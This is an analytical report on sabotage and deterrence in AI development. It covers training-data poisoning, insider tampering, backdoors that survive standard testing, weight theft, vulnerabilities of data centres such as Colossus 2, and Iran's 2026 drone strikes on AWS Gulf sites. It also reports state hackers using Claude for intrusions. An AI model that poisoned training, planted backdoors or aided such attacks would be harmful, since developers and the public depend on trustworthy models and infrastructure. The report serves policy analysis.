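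Protection against silent errors is also improving. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that checks for suspicious updates to the weights and repeats the latest step whenever it finds one, which limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the training of two small models close to normal despite deliberately injected faults, while adding 2 to 7 per cent to the running time. Both teams designed their defences for accidents, so an intruder who knew about the checks might avoid them or switch them off.

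An insider has the best chance of doing that. In 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern whom it accused of maliciously interfering with model training. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that the intern did this in June and July because of a grievance over how resources were allocated. The intern denied it, and ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Posts on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10 million (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, 2024), but ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated and said its large models were unaffected. If the allegation is true, one junior employee disrupted a research project for weeks. But the company had a suspect by August, and a foreign agent would have to expect a similar investigation.

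### Whether quiet sabotage gives leverage

A state that wants to threaten a rival with these attacks needs some control over whom they hit and when, and poisoned web text offers very little. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so poison meant for an American company could end up in Chinese models as well. The attacker could warn its own developers what to filter out, but each person who knows makes a leak more likely. The poison also has to be online before the developer collects the data, which may be long before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The attacker therefore can't use it to respond to a rival that has just crossed a red line.

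Tampering with a run in progress can be better aimed and timed, but it needs an insider or a deep intrusion, and the developer's recovery systems will help undo the damage. It may also miss the dangerous stage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a small amount of further training on an existing model might be enough to produce a worrying ability, leaving other states little time to notice and intervene. Developers also tend to choose the data for that later training privately, so attackers can't easily poison it by posting on the web.

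The attacks are likely to get harder to repeat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that states will run out of sabotage methods as their rivals discover and block each one, which would weaken the deterrent every year. Ordinary breakdowns would also make repeated attacks less effective, because they give developers a reason to keep improving their recovery systems even without the threat of attack.

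These attacks are also hard to attribute, because the victim may blame a faulty chip, a software bug or its own choice of data. If nobody recognises the attack, it cannot work as a deterrent signal.

These attacks therefore look more useful for causing delay and doubt than for making threats, and doubt may be the more valuable effect. Delaney suggests that China might claim to have hidden a backdoor in an American model. Hu and colleagues' experiment makes this more plausible, since passing the usual tests would not show that the model had no backdoor. But a government that distrusted the model could still use it for research under close supervision, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the decisive lead to come from research.

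### Spoiling a model and stealing it

Unlike sabotage, stealing a model's weights does not slow the leader, who still has them and can go on working. It narrows the gap by moving the thief forward. A state that mainly fears falling behind may therefore prefer theft. If it fears that a superintelligence will escape human control, theft makes matters worse, because a second country then has the same dangerous model.

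Sabotage can also put continued theft at risk. A spy with access to the weights can keep copying new versions for as long as nobody notices, but corrupting a training run could set off an investigation that ends that access. A state that stole a rival's best model could also acquire a backdoor hidden in the weights, possibly one that the owner had left there on purpose.

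## Attack and defence of a large American AI campus

Checkpoints and spare machines protect a training run against tampering but help little if the whole site stops working. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, Tennessee, illustrates how much capacity a single attack could remove and how soon the owner might restore it.

### How much one site matters

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site's computing equipment could draw about 946 megawatts in September 2026. It puts the capital cost at $35.8 billion and the computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI has since raised its figures to 1,246 megawatts and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, which would make Colossus 2 the largest AI data centre by both power and computing capacity.

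SpaceXAI also owns an older site in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts at 276,000 H100-equivalents. On the September figures, Colossus 2 has about 80 per cent of the two sites' combined capacity. That is roughly 5 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that the world had at the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2's share of the world total in September was probably a little lower, because the world added more chips over the summer.

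Losing the site would hurt its owner far more than AI development in general. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If additions had always grown at that pace, the world would have gained about 4 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2026, enough to replace Colossus 2's capacity in three or four weeks. SpaceXAI would wait much longer to replace its chips, since most large AI companies already want more than they can get.

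The damage would also affect SpaceXAI's customers. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, both use Colossus 2, and Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two sites, and that either party can end the deal on 90 days' notice. If SpaceXAI lost Colossus 2, it could therefore take back Colossus 1 within about three months to replace a quarter of the lost capacity. Anthropic would then lose Colossus 1 as well, but it would still have other suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, before it rented anything in Memphis.

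### What would be slow to replace

A campus needs power, cooling, chips and network connections all at once, so an outage lasts as long as the slowest repair that the owner can't work around. The waiting time for new equipment is only a rough guide to the length of an outage, because the owner may have spares, rent substitutes or pay another buyer to give up a place in the queue.

The best-documented waits are for large transformers, which change the voltage of the electricity a site receives or generates. A mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers, according to Power Magazine. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives 143 weeks for the type that connects power stations to high-voltage lines. By May 2026, analysts at the accounting firm PwC were quoting up to four years for high-capacity units, according to pv magazine (2026).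 These waits are all several times Delaney's six-month minimum for successful sabotage.

The shortage may get worse. A Johns Hopkins University study found that American supplies of transformers and similar equipment could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Data centres could cause up to two-thirds of the gap. The study also found that a trade disruption would raise the transformer shortfall to 25 per cent (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). A crisis serious enough for China to attack American data centres would probably disrupt trade too, so waits for equipment may be longer than in peacetime.

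However, AI companies are unusually good at getting equipment ahead of other buyers. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Trapnell that utilities already have to outbid data-centre developers who can pay extra for speed. A company with more than a billion dollars a month at stake could pay a great deal extra, and households and utilities would then bear some of the damage as they waited longer for their own equipment.

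Power generation can be quicker to restore. Colossus 2 runs on gas turbines, and when opponents sought an emergency injunction to shut them down, the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. But many of these turbines are mobile, and Cleanview reports that the company added about 500 megawatts of them between March and May 2026. For large permanent turbines, however, S&P Global reported in 2025 that American buyers were waiting as long as seven years.

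Published lead times for cooling equipment are harder to find, but Epoch AI's satellite images give some idea. They show that a large block of cooling equipment, added after October 2025, was running by April 2026. Six months is fast, and the company had presumably ordered the parts well in advance.

Chips and memory are the most serious loss, because the owner may be unable to replace them even with enough money. Replacements depend on TSMC and on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI thinks was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. An attack that cut the power but spared the chips might set the owner back by months. If it also destroyed the chips, the owner would have to order and wait for roughly 550,000 new GPUs (Cleanview's estimate), or rent from competitors. Russia has a harder problem after the strikes on Yandex, because it cannot easily buy American-designed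 chips.

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the American government, estimated in 2025 that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Gladstone withheld the method, so outsiders can't check the claim. The duration is plausible given the waits for replacement equipment, but the cost estimate leaves out what a state would risk by attacking.

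### Volt Typhoon and access held in reserve

A state can also prepare to disrupt infrastructure years before deciding whether to do it. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that American agencies believe work for the Chinese state. In February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI said in a joint advisory with several partners that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies thought the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and concluded with high confidence that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war.

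The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan during a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Their remarks were indirect, but the American officials present took them as a tacit admission and a warning. China publicly denies responsibility. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had invented its connection to China.

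If the Journal's account is right, Volt Typhoon shows how covert access can become a threat without an attack. The United States learned first that China could probably disrupt important services, and then which policy China objected to. But Chinese officials weakened the threat by not saying how much support for Taiwan would be too much, and China's public denial made the warning easier to ignore. China's capability also weakened once the intrusions were discovered, because the FBI and the affected companies could begin removing the intruders. There is no public sign that the United States changed its Taiwan policy as a result.

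The intrusions are also weaker evidence about AI than they may seem. The advisory named no AI data centre, and the warning concerned Taiwan rather than superintelligence. A failure of the public grid alone would not stop a site that generates its own electricity, but most American data centres rely on the grid, and all of them need communications. China could use the same kind of access to enforce a red line on AI, but it would first have to tell the United States where the line was.

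AI is making this kind of access easier to gain. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers succeeded in only a few cases. In April 2026 Anthropic said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system. More than 99 per cent of them were still unfixed. Anthropic gave the model first to companies that maintain important software, so they could start fixing the flaws.

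Finding flaws has therefore become much faster, while installing repairs still takes time. The delay is likely to be longest for the equipment that runs power and cooling, since updating it may require a shutdown. This delay favours attackers for now. Faster discovery also makes stored access less durable, because defenders with the same AI tools may soon find and fix the flaw it depends on. A state that has spent years getting into a rival's network may then feel pressure to use its access before losing it, which is a problem for a deterrent meant to be held in reserve.

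### Air defence, spare parts and copies

Air defence is affordable in principle for a site as valuable as Colossus 2. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that a new Patriot battery and its missiles cost about $1.1 billion, or 3 per cent of what Colossus 2 cost to build. But Patriot batteries are scarce, the army would want them near the fighting, and a single battery can run out of missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles.

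Distance protects a site in Tennessee from most weapons, but not from small drones launched nearby. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones it had smuggled deep into Russia to damage bombers at several air bases. American law generally allows only government bodies to jam or shoot down drones, so SpaceXAI could not solve this problem just by buying its own defences.

Spare parts would be better value. If SpaceXAI spent $500 million on spare transformers and cooling equipment, that would equal about 1.4 per cent of the site's capital cost, or 12 days of Anthropic's payments, so the spares would be worth buying if they were likely to shorten an outage by even a few weeks. The main drawback is for others, because while transformers are scarce, any that a company stores are unavailable to utilities.

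Copying the model elsewhere is cheaper still. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes, and a full checkpoint might take up 30. A connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could send the full checkpoint in 40 minutes. After an attack, the developer would still have the model but would need somewhere to run it.

### Stronger computer security

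Every extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) described 38 ways of stealing weights and proposed five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 routine operations by the most capable states. Level 5 should stop those states even when the theft is a top priority for them. RAND thought that level 5 was not yet possible and that a company would probably need government help to reach it.

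Developers have since tightened their security. In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 new controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. These limits help defend against theft because weights are large and would take a long time to copy out. The limits also complicate the off-site backups that protect against a strike, unless the developer creates a separate, well-guarded route for backups.

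Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended RAND's level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to be most alarmed at roughly this point, so stealing or sabotaging the model would become a top priority for them. By RAND's definitions, level 4 would not be enough to protect the model against a top-priority attack by such rivals.

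RAND's levels also measure protection from theft, not from disruption. A developer could make its weights almost impossible to steal and still leave the cooling controls open to an intruder. That combination is close to ideal for MAIM, because terrorists could not get the model while rival states could still stop the work. But there is little reason to expect it to last, because intruders use many of the same routes to damage a site as to steal from it, and a company that closes those routes to prevent theft also makes sabotage harder.

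### Spreading the work over several sites

Developers could also make each site less important by spreading training across several. Chips that constantly pool their results work best close together, but *DiLoCo* (Douillard and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, lets groups of machines work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. With eight groups, it matched the quality of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though the models were small, with at most 400 million parameters.

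The start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines in several countries. The machines spent 96 per cent of the time computing when they were all in the United States, and 83 per cent when they were spread over three continents. Large developers can afford much better connections, and Google trained its biggest Gemini 1.0 model across several data centres in 2023.

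As a rough calculation, suppose that a training run takes 100 days at one site, and that an attack halfway through would close the site for 180 days. Spreading the run over five equal sites makes it 10 per cent slower, so it takes 110 days. If an attack then removes one of the five sites halfway through, the other four need about 14 extra days to finish. Spreading the run therefore adds 10 days whether or not an attack comes, but cuts the delay from an attack by about 166 days, so it saves time on average if the chance of an attack is above 6 per cent.

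These numbers are invented, and an attacker might hit more than one site, though that would take more preparation and carry a greater risk of war. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone. The five largest have 4.4 gigawatts, so destroying all five would leave 72 per cent of the tracked capacity intact.

Research may be even harder to stop than training. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to final training runs. Some experiments need a very large cluster, but a developer can run many of them separately, wherever it has chips. The intelligence recursion that MAIM is meant to prevent would consist largely of AI systems doing this kind of research. A strike on the biggest American campus could therefore delay the next large model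 without stopping the research that rivals fear most.

### Whether burial takes three to five times as long

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a standard one and would raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. MAIM depends on this estimate being roughly right, because a developer that could bury its chips cheaply and quickly would have much less to fear from a strike.

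The number of years this multiple implies depends on how long a normal build takes, which varies a lot. Epoch AI says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so three to five times that is up to six to ten years. Colossus 2 was much quicker. Builders began clearing land in February 2025 and the first cluster was running by October, so three to five times that would be only two to three years. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that xAI, as the company was formerly called, did in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15. But xAI had a head start because it moved into an existing warehouse.

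No publicly known underground data centre comes near a gigawatt, so the best comparisons are military. Workers began digging the American command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, in 1961, and it opened in 1966. Those five years are two and a half times Epoch AI's two-year limit, and about seven times as long as the first stage of Colossus 2 took. The mountain complex covers roughly five acres, while the first building at Colossus 2 covers about 23. Modern tunnelling is faster, so it looks plausible that a new site dug from solid rock would take three to five times as long to build as one on the surface. Using a suitable old mine, as the Lefdal data centre in Norway does, might shorten that considerably.

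Even a modest delay would be a serious disadvantage in a race. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued and a bunker took two years longer to build than rivals' surface sites, the power of the largest sites would grow about fivefold during the delay. Epoch AI also found that a leading chip typically stays in use for training frontier models for about four years after its release, so the owner would have to keep replacing hundreds of thousands of processors, which is harder in a tunnel.

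Burial also leaves part of the site exposed. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the owner has to get a gigawatt of heat out of the mountain, which requires some cooling equipment at the surface. The power lines or the fuel supply must also be at the surface. A bunker would protect the chips, which are the hardest part to replace. An attack on the surface equipment would cause an interruption rather than a permanent loss, because the owner could repair that equipment in months if it had spares. US strikes seriously damaged Fordow, the Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, in 2025, so a deep site would not be completely safe, at least from the United States.

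### Why defence can look like preparation for a breakout

All these measures make an attack less harmful, which under MAIM gives rivals a reason to worry. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the general problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978): one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. He thought the danger was smaller when states could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A bunker does not help them do so, because it could protect either a chatbot service or a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather leave the most important sites exposed, by analogy with the ABM Treaty.

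How much a defence alarms a rival depends on what it suggests about the owner's plans. In the earlier worked example, a rival attacked if the chance of success, $s$, times the harm averted exceeded the expected cost of retaliation, $C$. But the rival can't be sure that there is any harm to avert. If $b$ is its estimate of the chance that a project is a bid for dominance, and $H$ is the harm that such a bid would do to it, the rival attacks if

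$$s \times b \times H > C.$$

Suppose that $H$ is 500, $C$ is 50, $s$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.1. The left side is 40, which is less than $C$, so the rival does nothing. The owner then starts digging a bunker, and the rival raises $b$ to 0.3 because it can't think of an innocent reason for such an expensive project. The left side rises to 120, so the rival has reason to attack. Once the bunker is finished, $s$ might fall to 0.2 and the left side to 30, which would make the site safe again. But construction takes several years, and the rival knows that its opportunity to attack will shrink as the work nears completion.

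If spare transformers and off-site copies cut $s$ to 0.4 and leave $b$ at 0.1, the left side falls to 20 at once. Any sensible company might buy them as insurance against storms and fires, so the purchase is weak evidence of its ambitions. Developers also spread training over several sites for an ordinary business reason, which is to find enough electricity. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues could recommend these cheaper measures with the least risk of provoking an attack.

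Their drawback is that rivals may not see them. A rival that overestimates $s$ could attack believing that one strike will stop the work, find it continuing elsewhere, and then have to choose between giving up and escalating. The developer could avoid this by advertising its spare capacity, but then MAIM's threat would be much weaker, since everyone would know that an attack would achieve little.

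Circumstances also affect how rivals interpret a defence. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the plan for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates is reportedly under review after Iran's attacks in the Gulf. Few people would see a sturdier design there as a bid for superintelligence. An American company that began tunnelling in Tennessee, where nobody has bombed a data centre, would have much more trouble explaining its motives.

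## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. *Clouds of war* (2026), an article from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres. The debate about MAIM had previously relied on nuclear history, games and hypothetical calculations. Although Iran was not trying to stop a superintelligence, the strikes provided real evidence about how long a damaged site stays out of service and how people respond to the threat of more attacks.

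### The attack of 1 March

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Both countries host American forces, but Iran also targeted airports, hotels and oil and gas sites, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

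The next day, drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the attack before sunrise, but Amazon's log, quoted by 404 Media, puts the first impact at about 4.30 p.m. UAE time (4.30 a.m. Pacific).

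Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck one of the sites and started a fire. Within two days it confirmed that drones were the cause and warned customers to expect a long recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

The explosions damaged the buildings and their power supply. Firefighters then shut off the remaining power, including the generators, and water from the fire-suppression systems ruined more equipment. About 60 AWS services failed or ran badly. Three large Emirati banks, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride and delivery app Careem reported problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

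### Why the backup sites failed

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. Customers can spread their work across several zones so that the others take over if one fails. The UAE region has three zones, and Amazon had designed the system to survive the loss of one, but the drones disabled two.

One zone can't easily do the work of three. Suppose each zone can handle 100 units of work and Amazon keeps the total at 200, so that any two zones could handle everything. If two fail, the remaining zone can do only half the work. Many databases also record a change only if a majority of their copies confirm it, so a database with one copy in each of three zones can't record changes when two zones are down.

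The design makes sense for accidents, which rarely strike two sites at once. If each zone has a probability $p$ of being out of action at any given time, and the zones fail independently, the probability of losing at least two of the three is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent. But an attacker who wants to disable a region will target several zones at once. A 1 per cent chance of such an attack is more than 30 times the risk from accidents, and making each zone more reliable would barely reduce it.

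In April, AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain and the whole region went offline. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, attributes this to another Iranian drone attack.

On 15 September Amazon announced that it had permanently lost any data that customers had kept only in one of the damaged zones in the UAE, or only in the Bahrain region. Even customers who had used several zones in Bahrain lost their data unless they also had a copy outside the region. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones and would not give its next update on Bahrain until early 2027.

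Both regions have therefore been seriously disrupted for longer than Delaney's six-month minimum for successful sabotage. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon has had to plan repairs in a war zone, where new equipment could also be hit. The disruption was also much shorter for most customers, who restored backups or copied surviving data and moved to other regions.

### What Iran said it was attacking

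Iranian sources linked the strike on the Bahrain site to the military use of data centres. The Fars news agency said that Iran had struck the site to find out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, said it had chosen the site because AWS worked for the American military there. Tech Policy Press reported that Iranian state media also mentioned the American military's use of Anthropic's Claude model on AWS.

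RUSI's analysts think it highly likely that Iran chose the Emirati sites deliberately. Iranian weapons had been hitting other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and a data centre is a large target. Stray drones are also unlikely to have hit two separate sites belonging to the same company. The evidence for Bahrain is weaker, because the drone there may have missed the data centre or been aimed at something else. Iran has said the most about the Bahrain site, but it may have invented a purpose for that strike after a near miss.

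No public evidence shows that the strikes interrupted American military work. AWS is one of four companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude during the attacks on Iran. But American rules normally require military data to be stored in the United States or on American bases. Sean Gorman, an air force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that sensitive government work was in dedicated facilities in the United States, though the strikes might have affected some contractors' data.

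Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, suggests that any military use of the Gulf sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing files, because an army that needs quick answers from an AI system may want the computers close to the fighting. This is only a possibility, and RUSI thinks Iran almost certainly didn't know whether either enemy was using the sites.

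If so, Iran can't have expected much military benefit. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, whose governments had promoted the region as a safe place for American technology companies. Those companies account for much of the growth in the American stock market, so the strikes could also put pressure on President Trump. Ordinary people in the Emirates would feel the war when their banking apps stopped working.

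### When an attack on a data centre is lawful

Under the law of war, an attacker may target an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Every other object is civilian. These rules apply to both sides, whoever started the war.

A data centre that processes intelligence or runs an army's targeting software would meet both conditions. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough, because the particular building has to be in military use or almost certain to be later. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. The attacker also has to establish what the building is used for before striking, so if Iran really bombed the Bahrain site to find out what it was for, it broke this rule.

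Lawyers disagree about how firmly to judge the strikes. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) calls them likely war crimes. *Bombing Clouds* (ICT4Peace, 2026) is more cautious. It notes that a data centre that materially supported military operations could be a lawful target, but finds no public evidence that these did. Just Security's analysis likewise concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, and that outsiders lack the facts for a final verdict. Iran has published nothing to support its case.

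The harder dispute is about data centres with both military and civilian users. Suppose that an army uses 5 per cent of the servers in one and that hospitals, banks and shops use the rest. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military target if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the others. On their view, the attacker must still consider people inside and buildings nearby, but need not count the civilian servers as civilian losses. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh the loss of the civilian servers against the military gain, and must use a more precise method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers, if one is feasible.

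Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate even when an army uses it, because a drone can't pick out the military servers. SMEX, a digital-rights group in the region, thinks data centres should not be lawful targets at all. An exemption that broad would be hard to defend if armies moved their targeting systems into civilian buildings to protect them. SMEX seems aware of the problem, since it also wants governments and companies to take precautions against their data centres becoming lawful targets.

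The American view is awkward for American cloud companies because it gives an enemy the most freedom to bomb sites that the companies share with the military. American practice has also helped make attacks on objects with both military and civilian uses more common. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin say most histories of such attacks begin with the American-led bombing of Iraq's electricity system and bridges in 1991.

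UNIDIR says that an attacker must assess the military advantage of destroying a site without regard to any backups elsewhere. Just Security's analysis agrees that there is still an advantage, but says it will be small if the defender can recover everything from another site. On this view, good backups also make it harder for the attacker to justify harm to civilians. Such harm includes injuries or deaths if a hospital loses a critical system, but not mere inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance.

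Governments can reduce the danger by keeping military work in separate buildings, and the law requires them to take all feasible precautions. Companies could help by disclosing which sites are used for military work, but they usually keep their customers' names and locations secret. Without that information, a less careful attacker can claim that any site might be military, although the law requires attackers to assume that an unidentified site is civilian.

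These rules cover attacks during a war. A state that bombed a rival's training site in peacetime, as MAIM's more severe threats would require, would first have to show that it had a right to use force. Even in wartime, a data centre that had once trained a military model would be a lawful target only if it was still doing military work or was going to do so.

### From American companies to undersea cables

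The strikes did not protect Iran's own data centres. On 5 March American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran, and Moffet and Travers describe the bombing as a response to the attacks on AWS.

Iran widened its threats about ten days after the strikes, when the Tasnim news agency warned that American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets. The published list of targets, headed "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", included offices and other sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia, according to The Intercept (2026).

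In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of a huge AI campus that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with American partners, including OpenAI. Their video showed a map of the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that two people confirmed the location, which had not been public. The video therefore showed that Iran could find a site it had not yet hit.

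Iran renewed its threats in October, after a preliminary peace deal had collapsed in June and the United States had rejected a new Iranian proposal. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack such targets in the region if intense fighting resumed. PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), an interview on Iranian state television, gives the condition more plainly in its headline.

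On 21 October Yadollah Javani, an IRGC official, said that Iran could cut seven internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz if its own infrastructure was attacked. Two Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Tehran had detailed plans to attack cables in the Gulf (*Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, The Straits Times, 2026). One said that Iran would also try to prevent repairs.

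Cutting these cables would hurt the Gulf far more than the rest of the world. Less than 1 per cent of international bandwidth passes through the strait, according to Alan Mauldin of the research firm TeleGeography. The Red Sea route carries about 3 per cent of international demand and around a tenth of the traffic between regions. Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen could help attack that route, but Tehran has not publicly threatened it.

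In a CNN interview in late November, Rezaei said that attacks on American data centres in the region could cause a worse economic crisis than the Wall Street crash of 1929. *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) notes that Rezaei offered no evidence for this and that Gulf countries have shown they can intercept many of Iran's weapons. The first phase of Stargate UAE is expected to cost $30 billion, so losing all of it would be a severe blow to its owners but nothing like a depression. By comparison, Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

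### How the Emirates and the companies responded

Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the first attacks. The original plan, announced during a visit by Trump, was for a single campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE would probably build a network of data centres around the country instead. Reuters' sources described air defences with interceptors and jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. Officials were also considering putting some buildings underground, and the most sensitive military data inside mountains.

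These reports rely on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost. G42 said work was going ahead as planned, though it was keeping the details under review for security reasons. OpenAI said it was making good progress and did not mention a redesign.

Dispersal would leave some very large targets. Stargate UAE, with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, is expected to stay near the air base with some extra protection. It would have about the same capacity as the largest AI data centre operating anywhere in November 2026. The other 4 gigawatts could go to many smaller sites, but each would need its own defences, and the UAE can't put interceptors at every site.

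Construction of the UAE–US AI campus has continued. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that engineers were preparing them for operation and that work on the next phase was starting.

The cloud companies have not left either. Amazon told customers to move their work out of the region, but it says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and remains committed to Bahrain long term (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Microsoft plans to spend more than $400 million by 2030 on undersea and land cables across the Middle East, which would give traffic more routes around a break.

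The effect on insurance is harder to judge. Experts told Reuters that higher premiums could complicate cable repairs in wartime, and Stephen N R expects attacks on AI projects to raise insurance costs too. If insurers refused to cover new data centres in the Gulf or charged much more to do so, Iran could discourage investment without further strikes, but there is little public evidence that insurers have done either.

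### Whether any of it changed behaviour

As punishment, the strikes did real harm, but mostly to Amazon, its customers and two Gulf states, none of which had decided to attack Iran. They could not have deterred the American and Israeli attack of 28 February, because it had already happened. Iran published its list of technology companies only after the strikes. A Washington think tank had warned just before the war that the Gulf's new computing sites were vulnerable, but its warning was no substitute for a clear threat from Iran.

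The strikes also failed as coercion in the short term. The Tehran data centres were bombed four days later, and the war went on. The United States signed the preliminary deal in June, but by then Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz to much of the world's oil trade, which put far more pressure on Washington than the outage at Amazon did. No public evidence links any American or Israeli concession to the strikes on the Gulf data centres.

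The threats of October and November are a better test of deterrence, because they came before the act that Iran wanted to prevent. They also met several conditions for deterrence. Iran had shown that it was able and willing to hit data centres, and it had named the act that would bring a response. It implied that it would leave the sites alone if the United States did not attack.

The United States had not resumed large-scale attacks by the end of November, which was the outcome Iran wanted. But Iran was threatening military bases as well as data centres, and Trump had other reasons to hesitate, including continuing contacts through mediators and Iran's remaining missiles. The threats did not stop lesser forms of pressure, since the American naval blockade continued. At most, they made a return to full-scale war slightly less attractive to Washington.

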